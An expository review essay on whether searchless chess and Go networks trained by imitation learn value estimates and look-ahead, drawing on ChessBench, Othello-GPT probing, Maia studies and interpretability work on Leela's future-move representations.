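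Engines with both a policy head and a value head give some idea of how much trying every move helps, because the two heads share most of the network. In the ChessBench tournament, Leela's value head outplayed its policy head by 126 points, and AlphaZero's did so by 215. Lc0 (2024), the team behind Leela, found that value play was typically about 150 points stronger on puzzles. Part of these gaps may come from the heads' different training targets. But Leela's and AlphaZero's policy heads are weaker even though they are trained on the search's visit shares, which contain information about the runner-up moves. This suggests that richer labels would not close the whole gap for the ChessBench clone, and that trying every move accounts for some of it.

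An experiment could separate the two causes by training a network to predict state-values, then training a policy head on its internal activations to choose a move in one pass. If the policy head played as well as the value player, trying every move would matter little. Ruoss and colleagues did not run this test. They also did not report results for a cloned network larger than 9 million parameters, so we don't know how well pure cloning of Stockfish works at the scale of their best player.

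### Stronger networks since ChessBench

The strongest searchless results now come from Chessformer, the architecture that Monroe and colleagues built for both Maia-3 and Leela. Their Leela version has 191 million parameters and learned from a fixed set of games that an earlier network played against itself, examining 600 positions per move. The Leela version then played a tournament with the ChessBench networks, in which the 270M network's rating was fixed at 2299. Its policy head was rated 2374 and its value head 2466. The value head solved 97.2% of the ChessBench puzzles and the policy head 93.5%.

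The policy result is more relevant here, because the network chooses a move without evaluating every legal one. With a single pass, it outplayed a ChessBench network that did evaluate every legal move, using about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Lc0 found a similar result in 2024 on puzzles rated 2200 to 2800: the policy head of BT4, another Leela transformer, was more accurate than the value play of the 270M network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4's policy head also won all five games against a human rated above 2100, although five games are too few to establish a rating.

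These policy heads learned to copy a search, but the networks beneath them also learned from game results, so imitation alone does not explain their strength. Some of that strength also comes from the architecture. Chessformer includes a component that adjusts, for each position, which squares the network relates to one another. Monroe and colleagues found that, in small networks trained on the same data, using this component instead of a simpler way of encoding the squares added 83 Elo points. A network can therefore become a better imitator because its design suits a chessboard, even when the expert's moves contain the same information.

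Search still adds a lot of playing strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that scored 1,658 on its own benchmark playing from its policy alone, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrink as search increases, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* also identifies a built-in difficulty in copying a player that searches. The copy trains on that player's games but plays without search, so it makes weaker moves and reaches different positions from those in the games. The copied moves may also not suit the copy, since a sharp attack can be the best choice for a player who will calculate accurately on every later turn but a poor choice for one who will not. This would fit the ChessBench network's ambitious sacrifices and isolated blunders, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

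### The teacher's search is in the labels

The network in the ChessBench paper, first released in February 2024, plays without search, but it was trained on estimates that Stockfish had produced for each legal move by searching ahead. Golderg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, therefore argued that the paper was not evidence that a network could master chess by watching games, as many readers had thought, because someone who watches games sees only the moves and who won. Golderg estimates that Stockfish can examine roughly 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds. At that rate, Stockfish would have examined nearly four quadrillion positions to produce the 15.3 billion labels.

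Golderg argues that learning from watching games would be much harder, because a winner's moves are not all good. Some are mistakes the opponent failed to punish, and many make no difference to the result. Working out which moves contributed to a win is a long-standing problem in machine learning. Golderg thinks a network trained only to copy the winners' moves would probably play badly, especially if it knew nothing about how strong the players were.

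The argument about labels is correct, and Ruoss and colleagues describe their method as distillation, which means training one system to reproduce the outputs of another. A LessWrong post, *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, makes the same point and describes the network as an imitation of Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. The prediction about copying moves is less certain. The Go networks of 2014 learned only from moves people had played and reached a respectable amateur level. But their examples came mostly from good players, so they don't show how well a network would play if it learned from games by weak or unknown players.

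The differences between the three ChessBench targets affect what imitation teaches, though Golderg treats them as unimportant for this argument. The cloned network's labels also come from Stockfish's search, but they contain much less information about it. For a typical position, the action-value labels can convey up to about 200 bits (29 moves at 7 bits each), while the best-move label conveys fewer than 5. The action-value network learned an evaluation because its labels were evaluations, whereas the cloned network, if it contains an evaluation, had to construct it from moves.

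### What playing strength can establish

Memorising positions and their answers cannot explain a searchless network's good play. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle set also occur in the ChessBench training data. The overlap is larger for the ordinary test positions, at 14.7%, but consists mostly of early positions that many games share. Almost every full game soon reaches a position the network never saw in training.

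Networks can memorise their training data. When Silver and colleagues trained a Go network to predict results from human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They concluded that it had memorised the outcomes of particular games, and fixed the problem by taking each training position from a separate game. The larger ChessBench networks also overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games, but none of the main networks did when trained on the full 10 million.

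Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, and present this as evidence that transformers are more than statistical pattern recognisers. But their results show only that the networks' outputs resemble Stockfish's. If Stockfish gives a position a 75% chance of winning after following a series of exchanges, a network could arrive at the same number by representing those exchanges, or by learning that positions with an exposed king and an active queen usually score about 75%.

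Good play without search does little on its own to show whether a network has learned to recognize patterns or to approximate a search algorithm. Clark and Storkey hoped to imitate the pattern recognition of human Go experts, and they interpreted their network's success as a success for pattern recognition. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network that also played well in new positions without search, but they interpreted this as the approximation of a search algorithm.

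Puzzles seem to offer a better but imperfect test. The first move often makes sense only in light of what follows, but a network can get the solution right without foreseeing all of it, because it chooses again from the new position after each reply. If each correct move has recognisable features, such as a check next to a trapped king, a network could solve a long puzzle by recognising one pattern at a time. A commenter on Golderg's essay similarly points out that checkmate with two rooks takes many moves, but a short program can play it correctly by applying fixed rules to the current position.

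The effect of network depth hints that these networks may calculate ahead, but it does not settle the question. A network with more layers can do more steps of calculation. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth while keeping the number of parameters constant. Their networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Extra layers could carry a calculation further ahead, but they could equally build more complicated patterns out of simple ones. The low score at 4 layers also suggests that differences in how well training went affected the results.

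Ruoss and colleagues also varied how long Stockfish searched to produce each label. The student solved 84.0% of puzzles when Stockfish had 0.05 seconds per label and 83.3% when it had 0.5 seconds, so the longer search did not improve it. If the student were learning to reproduce Stockfish's search, labels from a deeper search might be expected to help. The result therefore fits the view that the student learned general patterns of evaluation, for which labels from a brief search are good enough. However, the student in this experiment had only 9 million parameters and may have been too small to benefit from deeper searches.

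## Do networks trained only on moves encode who is winning?

Researchers can't tell what a network computes just from how well it plays, so they have also examined its activations. One of the first networks they studied this way learned Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model only on lists of the squares played, without giving it the board, the rules or the results.

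### A board without a goal

Li and colleagues trained one version of this network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between human players. They trained both linear probes and nonlinear probes with a hidden layer to predict whether each square was empty, black or white.

| | Untrained network | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's top move is illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
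| Squares wrong, best linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Squares wrong, best nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising games cannot explain the low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues retrained the network after removing all games that began with just one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. Its top move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

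They also showed that the network uses its internal board to predict moves. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach.

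The network trained on random games represented the board more accurately, but it also had almost 180 times as many games to learn from, so random play is not necessarily better training data. With either kind of game, predicting legal moves requires tracking the board, so an internal board representation is not evidence of a goal.

A linear probe could appear to show that a network estimates who is winning when the network only encodes the board. Later work found that linear probes can read Othello-GPT's board accurately if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A weighted sum of the readouts for the 64 squares is also a linear readout, and one such sum is the difference in discs between the two players, which determines the result at the end of the game. A linear probe could therefore find "who is winning" even in a network that learned from players who weren't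 trying to win.

Li and colleagues did find one difference between the networks trained on random and human games that might reflect purposeful play. They changed each network's internal record of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of its chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost no squares mattered except those that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the network trained on human games. Li and colleagues attribute this to expert moves depending on features of the whole board. They may be right, but this network also represented the board less accurately and predicted far more illegal moves, so some of the extra influence could be noise.

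### What researchers have decoded from imitators

The closest comparison between imitation and training to win comes from Go. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) studied two networks. One used Clark and Storkey's design, learned to predict moves from 228,000 games, and reached the level of a good amateur on an online server. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program trained by reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo Zero was.

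Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 Go games in which volunteer reviewers had commented on the moves. They picked the 30 most common Go terms in the comments. For each term, they trained a linear probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position used it. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random position whose comment uses the term above a random one whose comment doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

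The two networks gave very similar results. The word "pincer", for a way of attacking a stone near the corner, scored 0.91 in both. "Atari", a threat to capture, scored 0.69 in the imitator and 0.73 in ELF OpenGo, and "cut" scored 0.64 and 0.65. Across all the words, including 60 ordinary control words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. The Go terms were also much easier to predict from the imitator than from an untrained network of the same design.

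This is good evidence that copying moves teaches a network about patterns that matter in Go. It provides little evidence about value, because few of the words concern who is ahead. The closest word is "point", which can mean either the score or a place on the board, and it scored only 0.59 in the imitator. The method is also purely correlational, and Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses these patterns to choose its moves.

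In chess, the closest thing to a value readout from a network trained only on moves is a count of material, the pieces each side has left. For *ChessGPT*, a personal project unrelated to Karvonen's similarly named network, Gillin (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on about 40,000 Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. A linear probe predicted the difference in material from the network's activations with a low average error. The error was smallest in the early middle layers, where probes for piece locations also did best. Gillin points out that the material count is a simplified version of the piece locations, which the network needs to play legally.

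Gillin's probes did much worse on tactics such as forks and pins, where their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In casual games, the network sometimes failed to take the opponent's undefended pieces. So a network can encode the material count accurately and still sometimes play as though material hardly mattered.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* studies networks that emulate human players at different skill levels. It reports that many concepts are easier to decode when the network emulates stronger players. Simple concepts are easiest to decode in early layers and complex ones in later layers. A related study of Maia-3, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), finds that a higher skill setting shifts computation toward deeper layers, and compares this to the way human players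 plan further ahead as they improve.

Tang and colleagues read an engine's evaluation directly from Maia-2, the only such readout from a network built to imitate. The readout was more accurate at higher skill settings, while simple facts, such as whether the player to move has two bishops, were equally easy to read at every setting.

Maia-2's training on game results could explain this pattern even if imitation contributed nothing. An extra pawn decides fewer games between beginners than between experts. A network predicting the results of beginners' games therefore benefits less from keeping an accurate engine evaluation in its final layers.

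In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on AlphaZero at many stages of its training, using concepts that included Stockfish's hand-written evaluation terms. The probes could read material early in training and subtler concepts later. In the journal version, they stress that many human concepts were readable even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

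But AlphaZero learned to predict the results of its own games, so its activations had to contain information about who was winning. Together with the Go comparison, this suggests that many familiar concepts help a network play well however it learns. If so, finding these concepts in a clone would show that it had learned a lot about the game, but not that it had learned the expert's goals.

### The probe nobody has published

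No published study appears to have tested whether a network trained only on moves encodes an engine's evaluation or the probability of winning. ChessBench's clone is the obvious candidate for such a test. Researchers have probed Chess-GPT for the board and the players' skill, but apparently not for value. The Maia networks were not trained only on moves, since they all had a value head during training.

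In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed the ChessBench network with 270 million parameters, which learned from action-values, not from moves alone. They looked for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, and could identify them with up to about 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deep ones. They conclude that the network's representations become less human-like in deeper layers. A simpler explanation is that the later layers keep only the information about the board that the network needs to score the move in question.

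*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a paper on the board game Hex, states that its imitation procedure "only learns a policy, not a value function". This describes the network's outputs, and nobody had checked whether its activations contained a value estimate. To produce value estimates, the researchers added a value head and trained it on the results of games that the imitator played against itself. They estimated that training a value function without severe overfitting would take more than 100,000 independent samples. If the imitator's activations already contained a good estimate, a small readout layer would probably need far fewer samples.

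### How a value probe could mislead

If a linear probe trained on ChessBench's clone predicted Stockfish's evaluations well, it might do so from material alone, because the side with more pieces usually wins.

The first control is a prediction that uses material and nothing else:

evaluation ≈ w₁ΔP + w₂ΔN + w₃ΔB + w₄ΔR + w₅ΔQ

Each Δ is the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and the weights w are fitted to the engine's evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, fitted this formula to Stockfish's evaluation network to measure how many pawns a queen is worth in its evaluations. The same formula gives a baseline for a value probe. If material alone explained 55% of the variation in evaluations and the probe explained 60%, only the extra five percentage points would need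 an explanation other than material.

A stricter baseline would train a linear probe on the board itself, written as 768 ones and zeros, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. This probe can learn a crude evaluation function without using a trained network. For example, it can learn that a knight is usually worth more in the centre than in a corner, or that a pawn close to promotion is valuable.

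An untrained network is also a necessary comparison, because random weights preserve much of the input. In Othello, probes on an untrained network got about 26% of squares wrong, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". An even better control would be a network trained to predict random legal moves. It would learn which moves the rules allow without seeing a player try to win, so any advantage the clone had over it would be more likely to come from the expert's choices.

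The choice of positions matters too. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tried to reconstruct the board from the first layer of a chess network that reads game records. That layer contains very little information about the board. The method scored 0.01 out of 1 without pieces still on their starting squares, but 0.52 with them. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so knowing how much of the record has gone by is enough to place many of them.

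A value probe has a similar problem in the opening, where most positions are roughly equal and a constant guess of 50% is nearly right. To avoid this, researchers could test the probe on pairs of positions with the same pieces but clearly different evaluations, and check whether it gives a higher value to the position that is better for the player to move. Counting material would then be right only half the time. Leaving out positions where a capture is about to change the material would also help, because a probe could detect the threatened piece and adjust the count.

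Engine evaluations are better labels than game results for training probes on networks such as Chess-GPT, whose activations contain information about the players' skill. The stronger player usually wins, so a probe trained on results could predict them by comparing the players without using the position. The labels should also give the position's value for the player to move rather than for White. Linear probes on networks trained on game records worked for "mine" and "yours" but failed for "white" and "black", so a probe for White's advantage might fail even if the network did encode who was winning.

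A more powerful probe might find information that a linear probe misses, but it might also compute the evaluation itself rather than reading it from the clone. Stockfish's evaluation network has only a few layers, which suggests that a small network can evaluate a position quite well from the board alone. A nonlinear probe could learn to do the same from the clone's internal representation of the board. Researchers would therefore need to train an identical probe on the raw board and count only how much better the probe on the clone performs.

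Pálsson and Björnsson tested how well probe accuracy reflects a concept's importance. They trained versions of Stockfish's evaluation network without any positions that contained a particular concept, such as only one side having a queen, and had these versions play games to measure how much strength each had lost. As a control, they included a deliberately useless concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance, and recommended more complex probes and comparisons with networks trained without the concept.

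### When the information does not reach the move

Maia-2 provides the clearest example of a gap between what a network encodes and what it plays. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder at its lowest skill setting but the best move at higher ones. They probed the network for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical fact, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the skill settings.

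This does not necessarily contradict the finding that concepts are easier to decode at higher skill levels, because all 172 concepts are facts about the current board. Tang and colleagues also found that such facts stay equally easy to decode, while broader evaluations do not.

Jiao and colleagues then asked whether the activations behind a blunder contained enough information to find the best move. They retrained only the network's final layer, separately for each concept. At the lowest skill settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest setting, so the same readout works for both strong and weak play. The activations contained the information when the network predicted the blunder, but the original final layer did not turn it into a good move.

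A retrained layer, like a probe, shows what can be computed from the activations, but not what the original network does with them. Jiao and colleagues therefore also tried steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, to find the features most closely associated with each concept. Strengthening these features raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. The accuracy of the concept probes hardly changed.

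Maia-2 also learned from game results, so none of this shows what a network learns from imitation alone. But it shows why a value probe needs a causal test. A network that imitates weak players must predict their mistakes, so it could contain an accurate estimate of who is winning and still give most of its probability to a losing move.

### An experiment that would settle it

ChessBench already provides most of what researchers would need to test this. They could take four networks of the same design and train three of them on the same positions. One would learn to predict Stockfish's best move, another its evaluation of the position, and the third a randomly chosen legal move. The fourth would stay untrained. Researchers would then train identical linear probes on every layer of each network to predict Stockfish's win percentage, and test the probes on pairs of positions with the same pieces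 and no immediate captures.

If the clone did no better than the network trained on random moves, imitation would not have produced a linear value estimate beyond what the board and rules provide. The clone could still have learned to compare moves, because an expert's choices depend on the differences in value between moves, not on who is winning. A second set of probes should therefore test whether the clone encodes the gap in value between the best move and the alternatives. Finding that gap but no overall value would fit the theory well. If researchers found neither, they would have to try nonlinear probes before concluding that the clone had no value information.

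If the clone scored clearly higher than the controls, imitation alone would have taught it something about who is winning. If it also scored close to the evaluation-trained network, it would have learned nearly as much about value from moves as that network did from evaluations.

The researchers would then need to test whether the clone uses this information by raising the internal value of one candidate move and checking whether the clone plays it more often. A random change of the same size should have little effect. The clone's internal representation of the board should also stay the same, because the direction for "winning" may overlap with the one for "I have an extra queen". If the change also added an imaginary queen, the clone would change its move because of the queen rather than the move's value.

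If the clone's choices did not change, the value information would probably be a by-product of other computations. If the clone reliably switched to moves whose value the researchers had raised and away from moves whose value they had lowered, it would be using an estimate of who is winning that it had learned entirely from imitation.

A network that copies people might also use its estimate of who is winning to predict how their style changes when they are ahead. Players often exchange pieces to simplify a won game, so researchers could raise the network's estimate for the whole position and see whether it starts to exchange pieces.

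## Do these networks look ahead?

Research on look-ahead is more advanced than research on value, but nearly all of it concerns Leela. Although Leela is not a pure imitator, none of its training targets specified later moves. If the network represents later moves, it learned to do so because this helped it predict the current move or the game's result.

In the main study, Jenner and colleagues switched off Leela's search and examined only the network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and it computes a move's final score from the activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

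### Finding positions that need look-ahead

In the paper's main example, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the column at the edge of the board. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook move follows, so a player who looks ahead would choose the knight move because of the rook move.

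A network could also learn to play this sacrifice from its appearance. Jenner and colleagues therefore tried to remove puzzles that simple patterns could solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
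- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The limit on the weak network makes the solution hard to guess. Because Leela must solve the puzzle, the researchers know which line to look for, whereas a network that fails could be representing any of many wrong lines. The requirement about the reply makes the third move predictable, since a different reply might call for a different answer.

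About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed the filter, and they are far from typical chess positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, as it does on g6, compared with 47% of puzzles before filtering.

### Changing the square of a future move

Activation patching needs a second position that is almost identical to the first but has a different best move. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept variants that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for it. Of these, they used the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the knight example, the change was on h6, where a piece would block the rook's check from h4.

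They then patched activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that Leela gives to the move.

In the early layers of the knight example, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ there. In the last layers g6 mattered most, because the network computes the score of the knight move partly from that square. But in the middle layers h4 mattered most, and that is where the rook lands two moves later.

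The same happened across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. As a demanding comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. Patching those squares lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%. If the third move's square mattered only because puzzles tend to have some important square, these squares should have mattered just as much.

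The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious for the network to need much information about it, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

The altered positions do not test whether Leela drops a plan when its continuation stops working, because the researchers selected variants in which Leela dropped the first move. A fair test would use an engine to find small changes to a position that refute the third move, and count how often Leela then stops choosing the first.

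### Moving information between squares

Information about the rook's arrival on h4 can influence the knight move only if it gets from h4 to g6. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in its input, could carry it. Each of Leela's 360 heads has a table of 64 × 64 weights that sets how much information each square takes from every other square.

When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

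A single attention weight out of about 1.5 million can have a strikingly large effect. But a drop that large occurred in only a minority of puzzles, so this connection can't be the whole mechanism.

Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute the effects of a future move. They found 78 heads whose weights match the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. A "rook head", for example, connects h4 with the squares that a rook on h4 could reach. If the network uses these heads to compute the effects of a later rook move, blocking them should make it less likely to choose the first move.

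To test this, the researchers took puzzles with more than three moves and blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in attention heads that matched the type of piece making that move. They left open the connection to the square the piece came from, so that the network could still represent the move. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These heads probably also have many simpler functions, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other.

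### Reading the next move from the network

The patching experiments show that a square matters, but not what information is stored there. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the third move. For each candidate square *y*, it computes a score from two sets of activations:

score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(first target)) + c

Here h denotes a square's activations after a given layer, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. The probe turns the 64 scores into probabilities and picks the most likely square. Jenner and colleagues call the probe bilinear because it multiplies activations from two squares, as an attention head does when it computes its weights.

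After layer 12, the probe identified the third move's target square in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reached 15%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer, so the network's own computation makes the information easier to read.

The probe's high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles. Leela solves all of them, and each has one clear line, so there is a single right answer to predict. The probe would do worse in positions with several reasonable replies. An untrained network is also a fairly weak baseline, for the same reasons as in value probing. Probing a weaker trained chess network would help show how much of the accuracy comes from look-ahead and how much from ordinary knowledge of which squares matter.

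The probe is also separate from the interventions. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a 2024 interview, Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils Leela's play, but that random changes can spoil it just as badly. It would be much more convincing if inserting a different future move made the network choose the first move that prepares it. Jenner said the team had no result like that.

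### How far the results extend

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. Nearly all the effects were smaller when Jenner and colleagues looked only at puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on a different square. L12H12 showed the opposite pattern, and the single weight mattered less than all its other weights together. Jenner also told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect, even after filtering. The team could explain many of these cases individually, but Jenner accepted that such explanations might not convince readers.

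In an online discussion of the paper, Jenner wrote that the look-ahead mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions, though this was an informal observation. Jenner's best guess in the interview was that Leela always looks ahead to some extent, but that simpler patterns often determine its move anyway.

The interventions also affect Leela's estimate of who is winning. Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments with the value head and found broadly the same results. For example, removing L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49. The move and the evaluation therefore depend on some of the same information about the future, at least in these puzzles. This is to be expected, since the two heads share almost the whole network.

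### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. It describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead. This count includes the present move, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the fifth move's target square had a measurable effect in most types of puzzle. Probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than on an untrained network.

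Cruz also found that the results depend heavily on the type of position, after sorting the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight example, the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. L12H12 matters most in three-move puzzles of this type. When the reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head has a strong effect.

The same pattern holds later in a line. Suppose a player moves a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player then moves a piece to a different square. Patching that last square has a strong effect, whether the sequence starts at the first move or the third. If the player instead recaptures on the same square, patching it has little effect.

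This evidence partly supports both interpretations of the network. Using the same mechanism at different distances is more efficient than learning a separate pattern for each one, and suggests something like a reusable procedure. But a general procedure for looking ahead should not depend so much on whether the opponent captures. The heads also differ, with L12H12 more important when the line ends in checkmate and L12H17 more active in longer lines that do not. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

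Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time, so they did not claim that Leela searches. To look for evidence that Leela considers several lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square where B's follow-up lands often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the square where A's follow-up lands often made it more likely to play B.

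This suggests that Leela represents the continuations of both moves. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so lowering B's score automatically makes A more likely, even if the network never compares the two moves before the output.

Filan asked Jenner about a related test. The team had tried disrupting moves in a few hand-made positions with two ways to start a winning attack. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they disrupted one, and fell sharply only when they disrupted both. A network that evaluates a position by its best available line would behave like this. But the team never tested this systematically, and it does not appear in the paper.

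### Separate computations for each move

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin and colleagues broke the computation of a newer Leela network, BT4, into small parts, rather than looking for future moves in particular. They trained simplified copies of the network's layers, in which only a few features are active at once, and tried to identify what each feature responds to.

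Many features are simple. One is active exactly where the player has a pawn, and others follow the movement of a knight or a bishop. Some respond to tactical facts, such as a square from which the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. Two features in the last layer track who is winning, which is unsurprising in a network with a value head. Leela predicts the outcome on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When the "high value" feature was active, the prediction was above 0.8 about 90% of the time, but the feature was active for only 42% of such predictions. The "low value" feature, for predictions below −0.8, was right 83% of the time and was active for 78% of such predictions.

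Lin and colleagues traced how Leela arrives at a move by removing one feature at a time and recording how the move's probability changed. They then measured how the features that mattered affected one another. They call the resulting map of the computation behind that move a reasoning pathway.

Across many positions, the 100 most influential features in the pathways for Leela's top two moves overlapped by about 7% on average, where 100% would mean identical sets. This corresponds to roughly 13 shared features out of each 100. When Leela strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.6%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

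Leela therefore seems to work on several candidate moves at once and mostly keep them apart. This fits Cruz's result, including the possibility that the moves compete only at the output. It differs considerably from a conventional search, in which the program keeps comparing lines to decide what to examine next. Separate pathways also do not show that each one contains future moves. Lin and colleagues report that, in one position, their method recovered the look-ahead pattern and found a more complete chain of computation than the earlier study did.

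### A checkmate that Leela almost misses

In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. Leela assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it assigns to a pawn capture that does not win immediately. Still, the network represents much of the relevant information. Several features encode that White's bishop on d3 would protect the queen on h7. Reversing those features lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 0.7%, and adding a false signal that Black's rook defends h7 lowered it from 28.8% to 9.3%.

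They then removed White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. They also tried leaving the pawn on the board and removing only the feature that detects it:

| White's move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Without the feature for the g2 pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

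Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela gives too much weight to defence in this position. Removing the pawn's feature weakened a feature related to whether the queen is protected. They suggest that the queen then appears in danger, which makes moving it more attractive. In the original position the queen appears safe, and the network puts less weight on an immediate win.

A program that checked each move for checkmate would play the queen move with or without the g2 pawn. Leela's choice instead depends on the combined effect of many considerations, and an irrelevant one can outweigh the checkmate. This is only one position, and the network may still have recognised the checkmate, since Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela sometimes reaches a solution in its middle layers and then drops it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that look-ahead ultimately determines the move.

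*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) also found little sign of search in the network of Leela Zero, a Go program. The network determines whether a ladder will work by the fifth of its 40 layers, mostly through a single channel. Du concluded that the network relies on simple heuristics.

### Multi-move patterns

The main challenge to the look-ahead interpretation came from p.b., a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, who discussed it with Jenner in the comments on a post about the paper. According to p.b., Leela may have learned to recognise multi-move patterns, which are positions where a familiar sequence of moves works.

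The knight sacrifice shows how this could happen. A network might first learn that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers its escape square, and a rook can reach the h-file. This rule would sometimes lead it to play the sacrifice in positions where it doesn't work. With more training, it could learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

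A network like this would need information about h4, because the pattern depends on whether the rook can safely land there. Damaging that information would make the network less likely to play the knight move, as Jenner and colleagues found. The experiments show that the network uses facts about the squares of future moves, but p.b. argues that they cannot show whether it got those facts by working through the line or by learning many conditions for a familiar pattern.

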